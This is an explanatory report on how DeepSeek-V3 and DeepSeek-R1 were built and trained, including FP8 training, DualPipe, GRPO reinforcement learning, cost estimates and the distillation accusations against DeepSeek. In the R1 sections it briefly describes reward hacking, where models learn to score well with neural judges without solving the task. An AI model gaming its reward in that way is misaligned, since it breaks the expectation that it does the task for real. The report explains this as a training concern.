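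DeepSeek took the idea from *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024), which in turn cites 2020 work by Qi and others. The models in the 2024 paper used separate output heads to predict up to eight tokens in parallel from the same vector, so the extra heads had no access to the token just before the one they were predicting. V3's module instead receives the actual preceding token as input.

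Gloeckle and colleagues' model with 13 billion parameters solved 12 percent more problems than a comparable next-token model on HumanEval, a programming test, and 17 percent more on MBPP, another one, but small models got worse. On multiple-choice tests, models with 7 billion parameters gained nothing from predicting two tokens and lost a little from predicting four. In school mathematics, two-token prediction helped after 200 billion training tokens but hurt after 500 billion. That is a bad sign for DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion.

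DeepSeek's own ablations look better. The small model trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and the larger one on 540 billion:

| Test | Small model, without | Small model, with | Larger model, without | Larger model, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
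| MMLU (multiple choice) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| Text prediction on the Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

The models with the extra objective were no better at predicting ordinary text. They did better mainly when they had to write out a solution. The gain in programming is probably real, because it matches what Gloeckle and colleagues found, but it is unknown whether it lasted through V3's much longer training. DeepSeek's comparison is slightly less strict than theirs, because they removed a layer from the main model for each one they added, whereas DeepSeek only added the module. In V3 the module raises the arithmetic per training token by roughly 4 percent, which is too little to explain the nine-point gain on HumanEval.

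The module can also speed up text generation through a technique called speculative decoding. As the finished model generates text, the module predicts one token ahead, and the main model checks that prediction during its next pass. The prediction is right 85 to 90 percent of the time, so each pass yields almost 1.9 tokens, and DeepSeek measured 1.8 times the usual speed. Zhao and colleagues note that this slightly reduces the cluster's total output, so the main benefit is faster answers for users.

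Developers have since found they can get this speedup without planning for it in pre-training. They now commonly attach extra heads to a finished model and train those at a fraction of the cost, according to *AdaMTP* (2026). In *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025), Samragh, Kundu and colleagues made a finished model nearly 5 times as fast in code and mathematics and almost 2.5 times as fast in general conversation.

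### Training in 8-bit numbers

Most laboratories trained their models with 16-bit numbers. FP8, an 8-bit format, doubles the H800's peak computing rate and halves the memory and bandwidth each number needs, but is less precise. V3 used a variant with one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, which leaves only eight steps between a number and its double.

Outliers are the main difficulty, because one extreme value can reduce precision across an entire matrix. To fit a matrix into the range of FP8, software usually multiplies every entry by a single factor that brings the largest one to the format's maximum of 448. Entries more than about 29,000 times smaller than the largest then lose precision, and entries more than about 460,000 times smaller become zero. DeepSeek instead used a separate factor for each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results that the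 network passes from layer to layer) and each 128 × 128 block of parameters, so an outlier affects only the numbers in its own group or block.

The chip's limited precision in addition caused a second difficulty. Multiplying matrices means adding up thousands of products, but the H800's fast multiplication units keep only about 14 bits of the running sum when they work in FP8. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2 percent. Its software therefore moves the partial sum after every 128 products to slower units, which add with 32 bits. The same units apply the scaling factors, so the small groups add little time. DeepSeek kept 16 or 32 bits for the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding, including attention and the routers, and for the master copy of the parameters.

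In both test models, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek considers this to be within the random variation between training runs. But a 0.25 percent difference is not negligible by DeepSeek's own standards, because the bias improved the loss of the 1-billion-parameter models by only 0.22 percent. FP8 may have reduced V3's quality about as much as the new balancing method improved it, though this would still be worthwhile for up to twice the arithmetic rate.

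The method is sensitive to the choice of blocks, though. When DeepSeek tried the simpler option of also using 128 × 128 blocks for the error signals that flow back through the network, training of the 16-billion-parameter model broke down in a run of about 300 billion tokens.

DeepSeek wrote that it had shown "for the first time" that FP8 training works on an extremely large model. Others had already used FP8, and Nvidia offered software for it. FP8-LM, a framework that Peng and others published in 2023, scaled each matrix as a whole, with factors based on earlier training steps, and used a less precise variant of FP8 for the backward pass. Using separate factors for small groups of values was also an existing idea, called microscaling, which Nvidia built into its next generation of chips.

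The strongest evidence against DeepSeek's claim is a November 2023 announcement by the American company Inflection AI that it had trained its model Inflection-2 in FP8 mixed precision on 5,000 H100s. The training reportedly took about 10²⁵ operations, three times V3's training compute. Inflection did not explain its method, so nobody could check or copy it, but if the announcement is accurate, V3 was not the first FP8 run on this scale. Zhao and colleagues later made the narrower, more defensible claim that no open-source large model before V3 had used FP8 in training. DeepSeek did contribute a detailed recipe for FP8 training and evidence that it works.

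### Why communication was the bottleneck

The eight chips in one of DeepSeek's servers exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. Chips in different servers use InfiniBand, a type of network common in large computing clusters. On the H800, NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, of which about 160 are usable. InfiniBand carries 50 gigabytes per second per chip.

Epoch AI estimated what expert parallelism would require if all the data traveled over InfiniBand. Each token's vector has 7,168 numbers of two bytes, and it has to reach 8 experts in each of 58 layers:

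2 bytes × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

10²⁰ bytes ÷ (2,048 chips × 50 gigabytes per second) ≈ 11 days

This covers only the trip out to the experts. Their results also have to come back, and the backward half of training repeats both trips. Four such trips would take 45 days of the 55-day run, and Epoch AI thinks the total could easily have exceeded the run itself.

The export rules had not slowed InfiniBand, so the calculation would be the same for a cluster of H100s. But the H800 has slower NVLink, the connection between chips inside a server. NVLink is nine times as fast as InfiniBand on an H100 but only four times as fast on an H800, so it can carry less of the traffic. Tensor parallelism needs fast NVLink, so DeepSeek did not use it. To fit the model into memory without it, DeepSeek recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them.

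DeepSeek first reduced the traffic between servers. It placed 32 of a layer's 256 experts on each of eight servers and limited each token to experts on at most four of them. For every token, the software adds up the scores of the two best experts on each server, selects the four servers with the highest sums, and chooses the 8 best experts from those. InfiniBand carries one copy of the token to each server that needs it, and NVLink distributes it to the chips holding the chosen experts. Sending only one copy per server already reduces traffic, and the four-server limit saves roughly another quarter, since eight experts chosen at random would sit on about 5.3 servers on average. The limit also keeps some tokens away from their best experts, and the technical report gives no figures for how much this hurts the model's performance.

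Tokens also travel to the experts in FP8, which halves the data sent. Together with the limit of four servers, this cuts Epoch's figure for the outward trip from 11 days to less than 3. The results return in 16-bit numbers, which takes just under 6 days. All four trips then take about 17 days instead of 45. This assumes that the network runs at its nominal speed. In practice, it reached about 40 gigabytes per second and lost further time to delays. DeepSeek found that communication between servers still took about as long as calculation.

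### DualPipe and the communication software

DeepSeek used a scheduling method it named DualPipe to run most of the remaining communication at the same time as calculation. In pipeline parallelism, software splits each batch into micro-batches, which pass forward through all 16 stages and then backward. Some stages have nothing to do at the beginning and end of each step, which leaves gaps called bubbles. DualPipe feeds micro-batches in from both ends of the pipeline, so most of the time a chip has a forward piece of one micro-batch and a backward piece of another. It divides each piece into computing attention, sending tokens to experts, running the experts, and returning their results. The chip can then calculate for one micro-batch while the other's data are in transit.

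The ingredients were known. Li and Hoefler had fed a pipeline from both ends in Chimera (2021). The zero-bubble pipelines of Qi and others (2023) split the backward pass in two, because other stages are waiting for only one part of its results. The other part computes how the stage's own parameters should change, and chips can do this work whenever they would otherwise be idle. The technical report compares the idle time of the different schedules:

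| Schedule | Idle time per training step | Example with 16 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B (the older standard) | (P − 1) × (F + B) | 45 |
| Zero-bubble (ZB1P) | (P − 1) × (F + B − 2W) | 15 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W) | 14 |

P is the number of stages. F and B are the times for a forward and a backward piece, W is the part of B spent computing parameter changes, and FB is the time for an overlapping pair. In the example, communication takes no time, F = 1, B = 2 and W = 1, so FB = 3.

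DeepSeek says that DualPipe significantly reduces bubbles even when there is little communication. Under the example's assumptions, it reduces them only from 15 to 14 compared with the zero-bubble schedule. DualPipe helps much more when communication takes as long as calculation, as it did for V3, because overlapping two pieces of work then takes much less time than running them one after the other. However, each chip has to store two copies of its share of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues found that bubbles still took up about 2 of the 20 seconds in a training step.

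Communication also takes up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of them for forwarding data, which left 15 percent fewer for the model's calculations. DeepSeek wrote the communication programs partly in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, so that they wouldn't slow down the other units. Zhao and colleagues recommend that chip makers build separate hardware for this work.

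Zhao and colleagues also describe a network design for clusters of up to 16,384 chips that needs one fewer layer of switches than a conventional three-layer network. They put its cost at about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for the three-layer network. But a conventional two-layer network can connect 2,048 chips at the same cost per connection, so the new design would have saved money only in the larger cluster that DeepSeek was unable to build.

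Overlap works well in training because the chips always have other tokens to process. It helps less when a single user is waiting for an answer, since the model has to finish one layer before it can start the next. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could write at most 67 tokens per second for a user over InfiniBand links of the speed DeepSeek used. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 chips with much faster links, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical. Speculative decoding would nearly double the first, but that would still leave most of the difference, which DeepSeek's software could not make up without faster links.

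### What the chip rules had to do with it

Only some of V3's engineering was a direct response to the chip export rules. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's NVLink was slow. It also matched the routing to the speeds of the H800's links. In the time InfiniBand needs to deliver a token to a server, NVLink can forward it to 3.2 experts there, so four servers are more than enough to reach 8 experts. DualPipe and the limit on how many servers each token is sent to would be useful on H100s too, because a model with experts on many servers strains InfiniBand on any cluster.

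The other techniques have little to do with slow links. The bias and multi-token prediction work on any hardware. FP8 training works on any chip that supports the format, and the H100 has the same peak FP8 rate as the H800. The rules may have kept DeepSeek's cluster small and so made the company more eager to save chip time, but a laboratory with fifty times as many chips would save the same proportion of its chip time by using these techniques.

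Most of V3's savings in training compute came from its sparse architecture, which predates all four additions. The additions mainly saved chip time or made the finished model faster.

| Technique | How new it was in V3 | What it mainly saves | Answer to the chip rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE (small and shared experts) | Known idea, refined by DeepSeek in January 2024 | Training compute | No |
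| MLA | New idea, first used in V2 | Inference | No |
| Bias for balancing experts | New idea from August 2024, new at this scale | Chip time, and a little training compute | No |
| Multi-token prediction | Known idea in a new form, new at this scale | Inference, and perhaps some training compute | No |
| FP8 with small scaling groups | Known idea, improved; first open recipe at this scale | Chip time | No |
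| Limit of four servers per token | Good engineering, similar to a limit in V2 | Chip time | Partly |
| DualPipe | New combination of known schedules | Chip time | Partly |
| Communication programs | Good engineering | Chip time | Partly |
| Training without tensor parallelism | Good engineering | Chip time | Yes |

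## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained, what it cost and what it took from other models (January 2025)

R1 uses the same architecture as V3. DeepSeek took V3-Base, the pre-trained network, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. In this process, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had released the first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek described R1's training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), first released in January 2025. A peer-reviewed version with more detail on methods and cost appeared in *Nature* that September.

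### How GRPO works

DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a small mathematics model. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The method then calculates the answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

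Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers to an equation and two are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely. If six answers were right, each would get an advantage of only 0.58, and the two wrong ones would get −1.73. If all eight received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the equation would contribute nothing to training.

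Training adjusts the model to maximize the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D

Here ρᵢ is the probability of the answer under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The two versions differ because DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time and then made 16 updates, each using 512 of them. The clip function limits how much the model can change based on old answers. With ε at 0.2, once a right answer is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective. DeepSeek found that a tight limit discarded the learning signal from many tokens. In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, it set ε to 10, which raises the limit to 11 times the original probability.

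D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself. If x is the answer's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the current model, then D = x − ln x − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. DeepSeek gave this term a weight β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. Some later papers omit this term, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which otherwise uses the same objective.

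The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the same clipping but estimates advantages with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. That network has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is hard when the model may discard its first attempt halfway through. GRPO saves memory and computation by omitting the second network, but GRPO doesn't seem to produce better models. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but almost as well after tuning.

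GRPO alone also can't explain R1's abilities. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised the small model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, a useful gain but far smaller than R1's a year later.

### R1-Zero

Developers normally fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, because it suspected that human solutions would limit the approaches the model tried. It gave V3-Base a short instruction to reason first and then answer. The model earned equally weighted rewards for answering correctly and for marking off its reasoning in the required format.

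Software could check correctness by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or by running a program against tests. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems, because models in long training runs learn to score well with such a judge without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

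Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Accuracy reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem.

The answers grew much longer during training, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider its work. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length jumped as a result. The new limit may partly explain the late change in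 style.

R1's reasoning ability came partly from its base model, V3-Base. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed Chinese and English within an answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. It scored 46.6 percent on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, while the ordinary V3 chatbot scored 86.1 percent.

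### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and used R1-Zero's output to train a more usable model in four steps:

1. Cold start: DeepSeek collected answers from R1-Zero to thousands of questions and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators and language models, including V3, rewrote them in a conversational style. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
2. First reinforcement-learning stage: This used the same method as R1-Zero, plus a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The extra reward slightly lowered performance but stopped the mixing of languages.
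3. Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples: The model from step 2 answered a large set of reasoning questions several times each, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, partly from V3's own post-training data, and fine-tuned V3-Base again from the start.
4. Second reinforcement-learning stage: This lasted 1,700 steps. Software still checked the reasoning problems, while two neural networks judged helpfulness and harmlessness in other answers. DeepSeek used those judges only in the last 400 steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

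The scores after each step show where R1's abilities came from:

| Test | R1-Zero | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | R1 (after step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
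| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was already almost as good as R1 at mathematics and better at science. The later training steps mainly improved the model's programming and made it pleasant to use.

Step 3 matters most for the question of distillation. The 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. That would take only about 2,000 GPU-hours at the speed of V3's pre-training, yet this fine-tuning alone enabled V3-Base to solve 78.1 percent of the AIME problems. Epoch AI notes that this would explain why laboratories such as OpenAI want to keep their models' reasoning secret.

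### How R1 compared with o1

When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported that accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering. It did not publish the method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek therefore had to work out its own method, but it knew that a working one existed, and a laboratory will persist through failed experiments more readily when it knows a rival has succeeded. DeepSeek tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately and tried a tree search like the one in Google's Go program AlphaGo, but it gave up on both for large-scale training.

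| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from China. o1 led on six of the 11 results that DeepSeek listed for both models. Epoch AI judged the two about equal for most purposes but thought o1 was probably a little better overall, since laboratories tend to publish comparisons that favor them. Results from the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, support this. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, and o1 solved 12.

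The widest gap is on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code teaches a model few facts, so the gap probably comes from the base models. OpenAI's may well have been larger or trained on more text.

R1 was also far cheaper to use, at about $2.20 per million output tokens compared with $60 for o1. These prices are a poor guide to what either model cost to run. Epoch attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin, though it does not rule out that R1 was also somewhat more efficient.

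### Two figures for the cost

The January version of the R1 paper gave no cost, so Epoch AI worked one out. It inferred about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of 4,000 tokens from the paper's charts. The number of answers per step was missing, and Epoch borrowed it from *DeepSeekMath*, reading that paper as 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. Generating a token with V3 at this length takes about 4 operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another 4:

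8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

If the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training, R1-Zero would have cost about $1 million to train. Another stage of the same size would have doubled this, but Epoch thought it might have overestimated the number of answers per step, so its final estimate was about $1 million for everything that turned V3 into R1.

DeepSeek released its own figure with the Nature paper. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* described it as the company's first estimate of R1's training costs. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000. (DeepSeek wrote the number of chips as 64 × 8,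 which some outlets misprinted as 648.)

The two accounts of R1-Zero differ in an odd way:

| | Epoch's assumption | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch assumed almost a hundred times too many answers, probably because it read the batch size of 1,024 in the older paper as a number of questions. That batch size seems to count answers, as the 512 in the R1 paper does. But Epoch's estimate of GPU-hours was only five times too high, so each answer took about twenty times as much chip time as it expected. Longer answers may explain part of the difference, though low utilization probably explains most of it, because even an average of 10,000 tokens per answer would leave a factor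 of eight unexplained.

Low utilization is plausible because a model has to write its answers one token at a time. A round of 8,192 answers and the 16 updates that followed took about 18 minutes on average. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, one answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. Many chips must have been mostly idle while the longest answers finished. DeepSeek used V3's extra prediction module to speed them up. Epoch had considered even a fivefold drop in utilization unrealistic, a mistake that partly offset its overcount of the answers.

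DeepSeek's $294,000 figure covers the runs that led to the released model but not the preparatory experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, the failed approaches or the salaries. Most importantly, it excludes the base model, V3, although headlines often presented the figure as the price of the whole model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that V3 cost roughly $6 million more.

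### Why this stage needed V3

Turning V3 into R1 took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as training V3. With an average answer of 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, R1-Zero's training required less than 1 percent of the arithmetic operations used to train V3.

Such a small run could work only because V3-Base was already good. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group is wrong. V3-Base averaged 15.6 percent on the AIME. If a model has that chance of solving a problem, 93 percent of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one right answer. If the chance is 1 percent, only 15 percent of groups will, and most of the computing is wasted.

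DeepSeek's early experiments fit this reasoning. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a dense model with 7 billion parameters or a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. These small models wrote longer answers but began to repeat themselves. Only the models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved. Factors other than size also matter. A 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model that specialized in mathematics reached 22.3 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

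V3's design also greatly reduced the number of chips needed to generate thousands of long answers at once. Its compressed attention (MLA) needs 2.3 gigabytes of cache for an answer of 32,768 tokens. Standard attention would need about 130 gigabytes, more than an H800 can hold.

R1 is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory can do without large amounts of compute. DeepSeek showed that a small additional training run can bring out abilities that a strong base model already has, but it first had to pay to train the base model.

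### Distillation as a rival explanation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta by fine-tuning them on the 800,000 samples from R1's training. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6 percent after distillation from R1, which required only about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Even a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o.

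The students benefited from the compute that had gone into V3 and R1, so counting only their own training compute makes the gain in efficiency look much larger than it was. If DeepSeek had trained its models on answers from OpenAI in the same way, part of their apparent efficiency would have come from OpenAI's compute, which DeepSeek would have obtained for the price of the answers. This way of replacing compute also works only while someone else trains a stronger model and sells access to it.

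Within days of R1's release, reports appeared that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek had used their models' outputs to train R1 (GMT8 Press, 2025). OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from developing competing models this way. The company did not release records that would have let outsiders check the claim.

In documents released with the Nature paper in September, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1's success depended on training on rivals' output, Scientific American reported. In the revised paper, DeepSeek added that it had pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but acknowledged that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model may therefore have acquired knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include text from OpenAI in the final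 phase of pre-training, when developers usually feed in their best data.

OpenAI made more specific accusations in February 2026. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, partly by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically.

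Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and MiniMax for more than 13 million. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and to rephrase politically sensitive replies so they would pass Chinese censorship.

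Anthropic responded by using software to look for such patterns in its traffic, tightening checks on new accounts, and sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. These measures make large-scale copying harder, but a single exchange made for distillation can look just like ordinary use. Neither company published the account records behind its accusations or showed that the outputs had been used to train V3 or R1, which were more than a year old by then.

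### How much copying could explain

Distillation explains R1's reasoning less well than its other abilities. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, two months before o1 came out, so the web pages in its training data can't have contained o1's answers. They could have contained answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o solves only 9.3 percent of the AIME problems, and a model can't reach 77.9 percent simply by copying its answers. DeepSeek also couldn't have bought o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI did not show it to customers. Copying o1's summaries and final answers might have helped with the cold start, but R1-Zero already matched R1 in mathematics without one.

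This argument relies on DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero, but a control experiment gives it some support. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which came out in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 18.1 percent on the 2025 AIME, whose problems did not exist when the base model appeared, compared with 4.6 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The experiment shows that the method works without text from a reasoning model, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek used such text for R1, whose scores were far higher.

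The question is more open for V3. Text from OpenAI's models in web pages could have improved V3's factual answers, code and style, but no public experiment has measured by how much. Every laboratory that collected web pages in 2024 picked up similar text, so it can't explain much of V3's advantage over models such as Llama 3.1 unless DeepSeek's data contained considerably more of it.

Deliberate copying would have mattered most in post-training, where small amounts of good data have large effects. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted had produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 750 million tokens, equal to 0.005 percent of the text in V3's pre-training but about a sixth of the tokens in R1's fine-tuning set. That much data could noticeably improve a chatbot's answers, or its reasoning if the copied model reasons well, but it could not replace the pre-training that made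 V3-Base a strong model.

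## The dispute over the $5.6 million training cost (2025)

The figure that made DeepSeek famous comes from a small table in the introduction to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

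DeepSeek counted the GPU hours and assumed a price of $2 per hour. It warns in the same introduction that the total covers "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total is therefore a final-run cost, which covers only the GPU time for the run that produced the released model. Development cost is everything a company must spend to be able to make that run, including experiments, failed runs, staff and hardware. Much of the argument in 2025 came from comparing DeepSeek's final-run cost with other companies' development costs.

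The table had been public for weeks when DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Many people then took $5.6 million, often rounded to $6 million, as the cost of training R1, but the figure was for V3. It left out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost another $294,000. Investors worried that if a leading model cost so little, laboratories might need far fewer chips than expected, and this worry set off the $600 billion fall in Nvidia's market value on January 27. CSIS noted some weeks later that Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered.

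Careful accounts also got details wrong. CSIS writes that the figure leaves out post-training, but the table includes it, at $10,000 for 5,000 GPU-hours. That entry is very low partly because V3 learned from answers written by an internal version of R1, and 5,000 GPU-hours could hardly have covered training that model too.

### Whether the figure is credible

Some critics suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost. Anyone can test this roughly with the rule of thumb for training compute. For pre-training:

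6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds of chip time

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip

The utilization this implies depends on which of the chip's peak rates one compares it with:

| Peak used for the comparison | Trillion operations per second | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
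| FP8, plug-in card version of the H800 | 1,500 | 23% |
| FP8, server version of the H800 | about 1,980 | 17% |
| 16-bit, server version of the H800 | 989 | 35% |

The 23 percent figure comes from Epoch AI, which assumed that DeepSeek used the slower version of the H800, a card that plugs into an ordinary server. This is probably wrong, because DeepSeek describes servers in which eight chips exchange data through NVSwitch, Nvidia's switching hardware for its NVLink connections. Nvidia builds such servers with the faster version, so 17 percent of the FP8 peak is likely a more accurate estimate.

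The 35 percent figure is more useful for comparing V3 with models trained in 16-bit numbers, and it is in the normal range for large runs of that kind. The percentage of the FP8 peak is necessarily lower because parts of the model ran at higher precision, where the chip is slower. DeepSeek also lost about 24 percent of the peak to idle time in each training step and to processing units reserved for communication. DeepSeek's engineers later published a fuller count of 250 billion operations per token, which raises the utilization estimate to about 39 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 20 percent of the FP8 peak.

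Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek under-reported the GPU-hours used to train V3. Under-reporting would have made its chip utilization appear unusually high, but V3's utilization was unremarkable. Epoch was more puzzled by why the run was so expensive. If the chips had run at their full FP8 peak, training would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours and cost less than $1 million. Epoch attributes the gap between these figures and the reported ones to the difficulty of training a mixture of experts.

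The check can't rule out a moderate understatement. If pre-training had taken twice the reported hours, utilization would have been about 9 percent of the FP8 peak, which is poor but possible. A tenfold understatement is much harder to believe, because it would put utilization below 2 percent even though DeepSeek had written its own communication software to save chip time.

DeepSeek could also have trained V3 on more text than it reported. Outsiders can count the published model's parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. Epoch considers the reported 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable for a model of this scale. DeepSeek would have needed almost 140 trillion tokens to bring the cost of pre-training to $50 million at the same utilization.

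Some also suspected that DeepSeek had used H100s, which no Chinese company could legally buy. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have had good reason to conceal this. It also cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's methods make most sense on chips with slow links, such as the H800. Which chip DeepSeek used matters for enforcing export controls but has little effect on the cost. Both chips do the same amount of arithmetic per second, so a run on H100s would have taken a similar number of hours or somewhat fewer.

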